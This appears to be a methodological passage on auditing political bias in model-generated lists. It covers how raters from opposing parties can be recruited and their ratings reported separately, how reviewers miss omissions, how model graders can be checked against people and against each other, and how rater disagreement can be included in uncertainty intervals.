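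### Recruiting raters from opposing sides

An evaluator of the ministers' list should therefore recruit supporters of both parties and report their ratings separately. Suppose ten supporters of each party consider whether it matters that a list omits party A's former treasury minister. Nine of party B's supporters say yes, but only two of party A's do. Two randomly chosen supporters of party B agree with each other 80 percent of the time, and two supporters of party A agree 64 percent of the time, but a pair with one supporter of each party agrees only 26 percent of the time. Reporting only the pooled figure of 55 percent would hide this split and make the raters look confused.

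To find out whether the split is stable, the evaluator can ask the same raters again a few weeks later and also ask new raters. If the split disappears, it was probably noise, and clearer instructions may help. If it returns, the two groups judge the case differently, and the audit should report that. Many annotation projects ask raters to discuss their differences until they agree. That works well when raters have misread facts, but when they disagree about importance, it would hide the disagreement, and the result might depend on who argued more forcefully.

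Separate ratings could let supporters of either party veto any list by calling it biased. A good check is to mix in some lists with eight names from party A and two from party B, and others with the proportions reversed. A group that rates both kinds of list the same isn't responding to the selection at all. If both groups' ratings shift by similar amounts between the two kinds, they agree about which lists lean further towards party A and disagree only about what balance is fair. Krismer describes a similar pattern in news research, the "relative" hostile media effect, in which both sides see a slant in the same direction but the side it hurts sees more of it.

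### Why reviewers miss what isn't there

Raters who agree may all have missed the same omission. A reviewer can look up any name on a list to see if it is wrong, but has to think of a missing name before checking it. Chen and colleagues show that even a reviewer who judges every case perfectly can't certify that nothing is missing without checking all the candidates or knowing how many there should be.

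One study compared how well models find wrong words and missing words, using 240 lists of English words with a given meaning. Each list had a complete version, a version with two wrong words added and a version with two correct words removed. The models had to say which words to remove and which to add.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words caught | Ratio | Unneeded additions per complete list |
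|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 86% | 15% | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 86% | 38% | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The two smaller models detected added words roughly six to seven times as often as removed ones. The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also proposed far more additions to lists that were already complete.

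GPT-5.1 seemed much more balanced, with a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.5. Chen and colleagues tested it on the same word-meaning task and on a second task that showed it all 15 candidate words and a simple rule. On the second task, it caught 64 percent of the removed words but also proposed additions to 54 percent of the complete lists. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 9 percentage points, with an interval from −1 to 20, compared with 30 points for added words. On the word-meaning task, the result for missing words was −27 points.

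The subtraction may be too harsh, because any addition to a complete list counts as a false alarm, while only the removed words count as successes. Even so, if a reviewer proposes additions to more than half of all complete lists, its suggestions are weak evidence that a particular list is incomplete.

Repeated review can also make a list's errors more one-sided. If reviewers mostly delete wrong entries, precision rises but recall doesn't change. In the school-assessment service, mistaken inclusions fell with each round of review while omissions rose. The grader eventually attributed 316 answer-key errors to omission and 33 to wrong inclusion. Because the same grader repeated only a quarter of its failures, these counts are better evidence that omissions were more common than of the exact ratio.

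Raters should see the full candidate list, so that nobody has to remember the missing names. The GPT-5.1 result suggests that seeing the list isn't always enough, and that raters should also judge every candidate. The same model was accurate when it judged words one at a time. For the ministers, raters would get short descriptions of all 60 cases, as in the reader survey, but in random order and without showing which ones the model named. They would decide whether each case qualifies and whether it deserves one of the ten places. Software would then compare their choices with the model's list.

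This takes longer than asking for an overall impression. If there are hundreds of cases, each rater could review a random sample from each party. A space for extra names is also worth including, because the candidate list can have gaps. Chen and colleagues tested models on words, so the exact ratios may not apply to people reviewing political lists. But people also have to think of a missing case before they can object to its absence.

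### Checking a grader that is a model

Models can give thousands of such verdicts cheaply, and their verdicts often match. In the notes published with the code for its even-handedness test, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict as Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent of samples and as GPT-5 on 92 percent. Human graders doing a similar task agreed 85 percent of the time, and Anthropic concludes that the models were substantially more consistent.

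Comparing agreement between the human graders with agreement between the Claude graders requires a correction for chance. The two Claude graders had a kappa of 0.76, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 75 percent agreement. If the human graders' verdicts were split in the same proportions, their kappa would be only 0.40. The human verdicts may have been more evenly split, which would make the gap between people and models smaller. High agreement also doesn't show that verdicts are correct, because graders can make the same mistakes.

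Two graders can agree closely overall but still disagree widely about one model. In the appendix to its results, Anthropic compared the Claude and GPT-5 graders on 250 prompts, and their even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 passed pairs of bland answers, as well as some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. Claude marked these pairs down. Anthropic suggests that the graders weighted parts of the same instructions differently.

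Some of the difference could be technical. Claude's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to possible verdicts, while GPT-5 gave only the verdict, so Anthropic couldn't match their thresholds exactly. Whatever the cause, evaluators should publish agreement for each tested model. If two graders disagreed on 4 percent of the answers from each of five models and 28 percent of those from a sixth, their overall agreement would still be 92 percent.

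*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) checked its grader more thoroughly. The study gave seven open models 5,600 pairs of invented conflict scenarios in which two countries swapped the roles of aggressor and target. The grader, Claude Opus 4.5, scored how differently the models treated the two countries, from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions. The same checks would work for lists, though the study didn't involve them.

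#### Human annotation

Two people scored 50 of the pairs without seeing the model's verdicts. Half were a random sample, and the other half were the pairs on which Claude and a second grader, GLM-4.7, disagreed most.

| Weighted kappa | All 50 pairs | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude and the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 and the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The two raters gave identical scores 66 percent of the time and scores within one point of each other 99 percent of the time. Weighted kappa counts these near matches as partial agreement. Both were master's students in language processing, so their agreement is weak evidence that raters from the countries in the scenarios would also agree.

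#### A second judge

GLM-4.7 found more bias than Claude did in every model, by 1.5 to 2.2 points on the 15-point total for pairs of countries in conflict or tension. The two graders still ranked the models in nearly the same order (correlation 0.93), so rankings are safer to report than absolute scores. Model graders can also agree with each other more than with people. Claude and GLM-4.7 agreed most about how answers assigned responsibility (0.78), the dimension on which Claude agreed least with the human raters (0.38). The human sample contained many pairs chosen to be difficult, which may account for some of that difference.

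Abboud and colleagues also measured how much bias Claude would find when no country had changed. They reworded only the opening line of some prompts and compared the new answers with the old ones. Claude gave these pairs an average of 2.54 points, against 3.78 when the countries swapped roles, so about two-thirds of the second score reflected ordinary variation between answers. An audit of omissions that included some complete lists would similarly show how often a grader reports a gap that isn't there.

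#### Hidden country names

Finally, the researchers replaced the countries with "Country X" and "Country Y" in 1,050 pairs and had the models grade them again. Claude's scores fell by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for fictional ones, so naming the real countries had added only about 0.2 points. The ranking of the models didn't change.

Hiding the names had a larger effect on which country Claude thought the answers favoured. Among pairs with a favoured side, the share favouring Israel fell from 78 to 50 percent and the share favouring the United States from 79 to 54 percent. Ukraine's share fell less, from 82 to 72 percent. Claude may have been biased about some of these countries, or hiding the names may have kept it from using knowledge that it had used legitimately. The experiment couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

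The direction matters in an audit of lists because the accusation is usually that a model favours one side. An evaluator can run the grader on descriptions of the ministers with and without their names and parties. If the party gap changes, both results belong in the report.

### Adding disagreement to the interval

An interval based only on repeated answers treats the raters' judgements as exact. When every rater on one side judges the same cases, the evaluator can include their disagreement with

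SE(total) = √(SE(lists)² + s² / k)

where SE(lists) is the standard error from the sampled lists, s is the standard deviation of the raters' results and k is the number of raters. If raters judge different cases, it is better to resample raters and prompts together and recalculate the result each time.

In the earlier examples, party A received 5.0 places on average in a large audit, while party A's supporters chose 4.5 of its ministers and party B's supporters chose 6.5. Suppose the audit's standard error is 0.15, and the survey had 25 supporters of each party, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group.

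| Raters | Places party A should have | Gap in the model's lists | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A's supporters | 4.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 to +0.9 |
| Party B's supporters | 6.5 | −1.5 | −1.9 to −1.1 |
| Both groups pooled | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 |

The pooled interval suggests that the model names too few of party A's ministers, but party A's own supporters think it names too many. Recruiting more raters would narrow all three intervals without bringing the two groups closer together. The evaluator should therefore report each group's result before the pooled one. If the evaluator has to give a single range, it should cover both groups, from −1.9 to +0.9, and the evaluator can't claim a direction of bias that both sides accept.

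The same approach works for model graders. Abboud and colleagues report 21 comparisons under both Claude and GLM-4.7, and 19 lead to the same statistical conclusion with either grader. In one of the exceptions, the researchers told MiniMax-M2.7 to accept the scenario's facts as accurate. With Claude as the grader, its bias score fell by 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.77. With GLM-4.7, it fell by 0.33, with an interval from a fall of 0.68 to a rise of 0.02. A range covering both intervals includes zero, so the instruction may have had no effect, and running Claude ten more times wouldn't settle whether it did.
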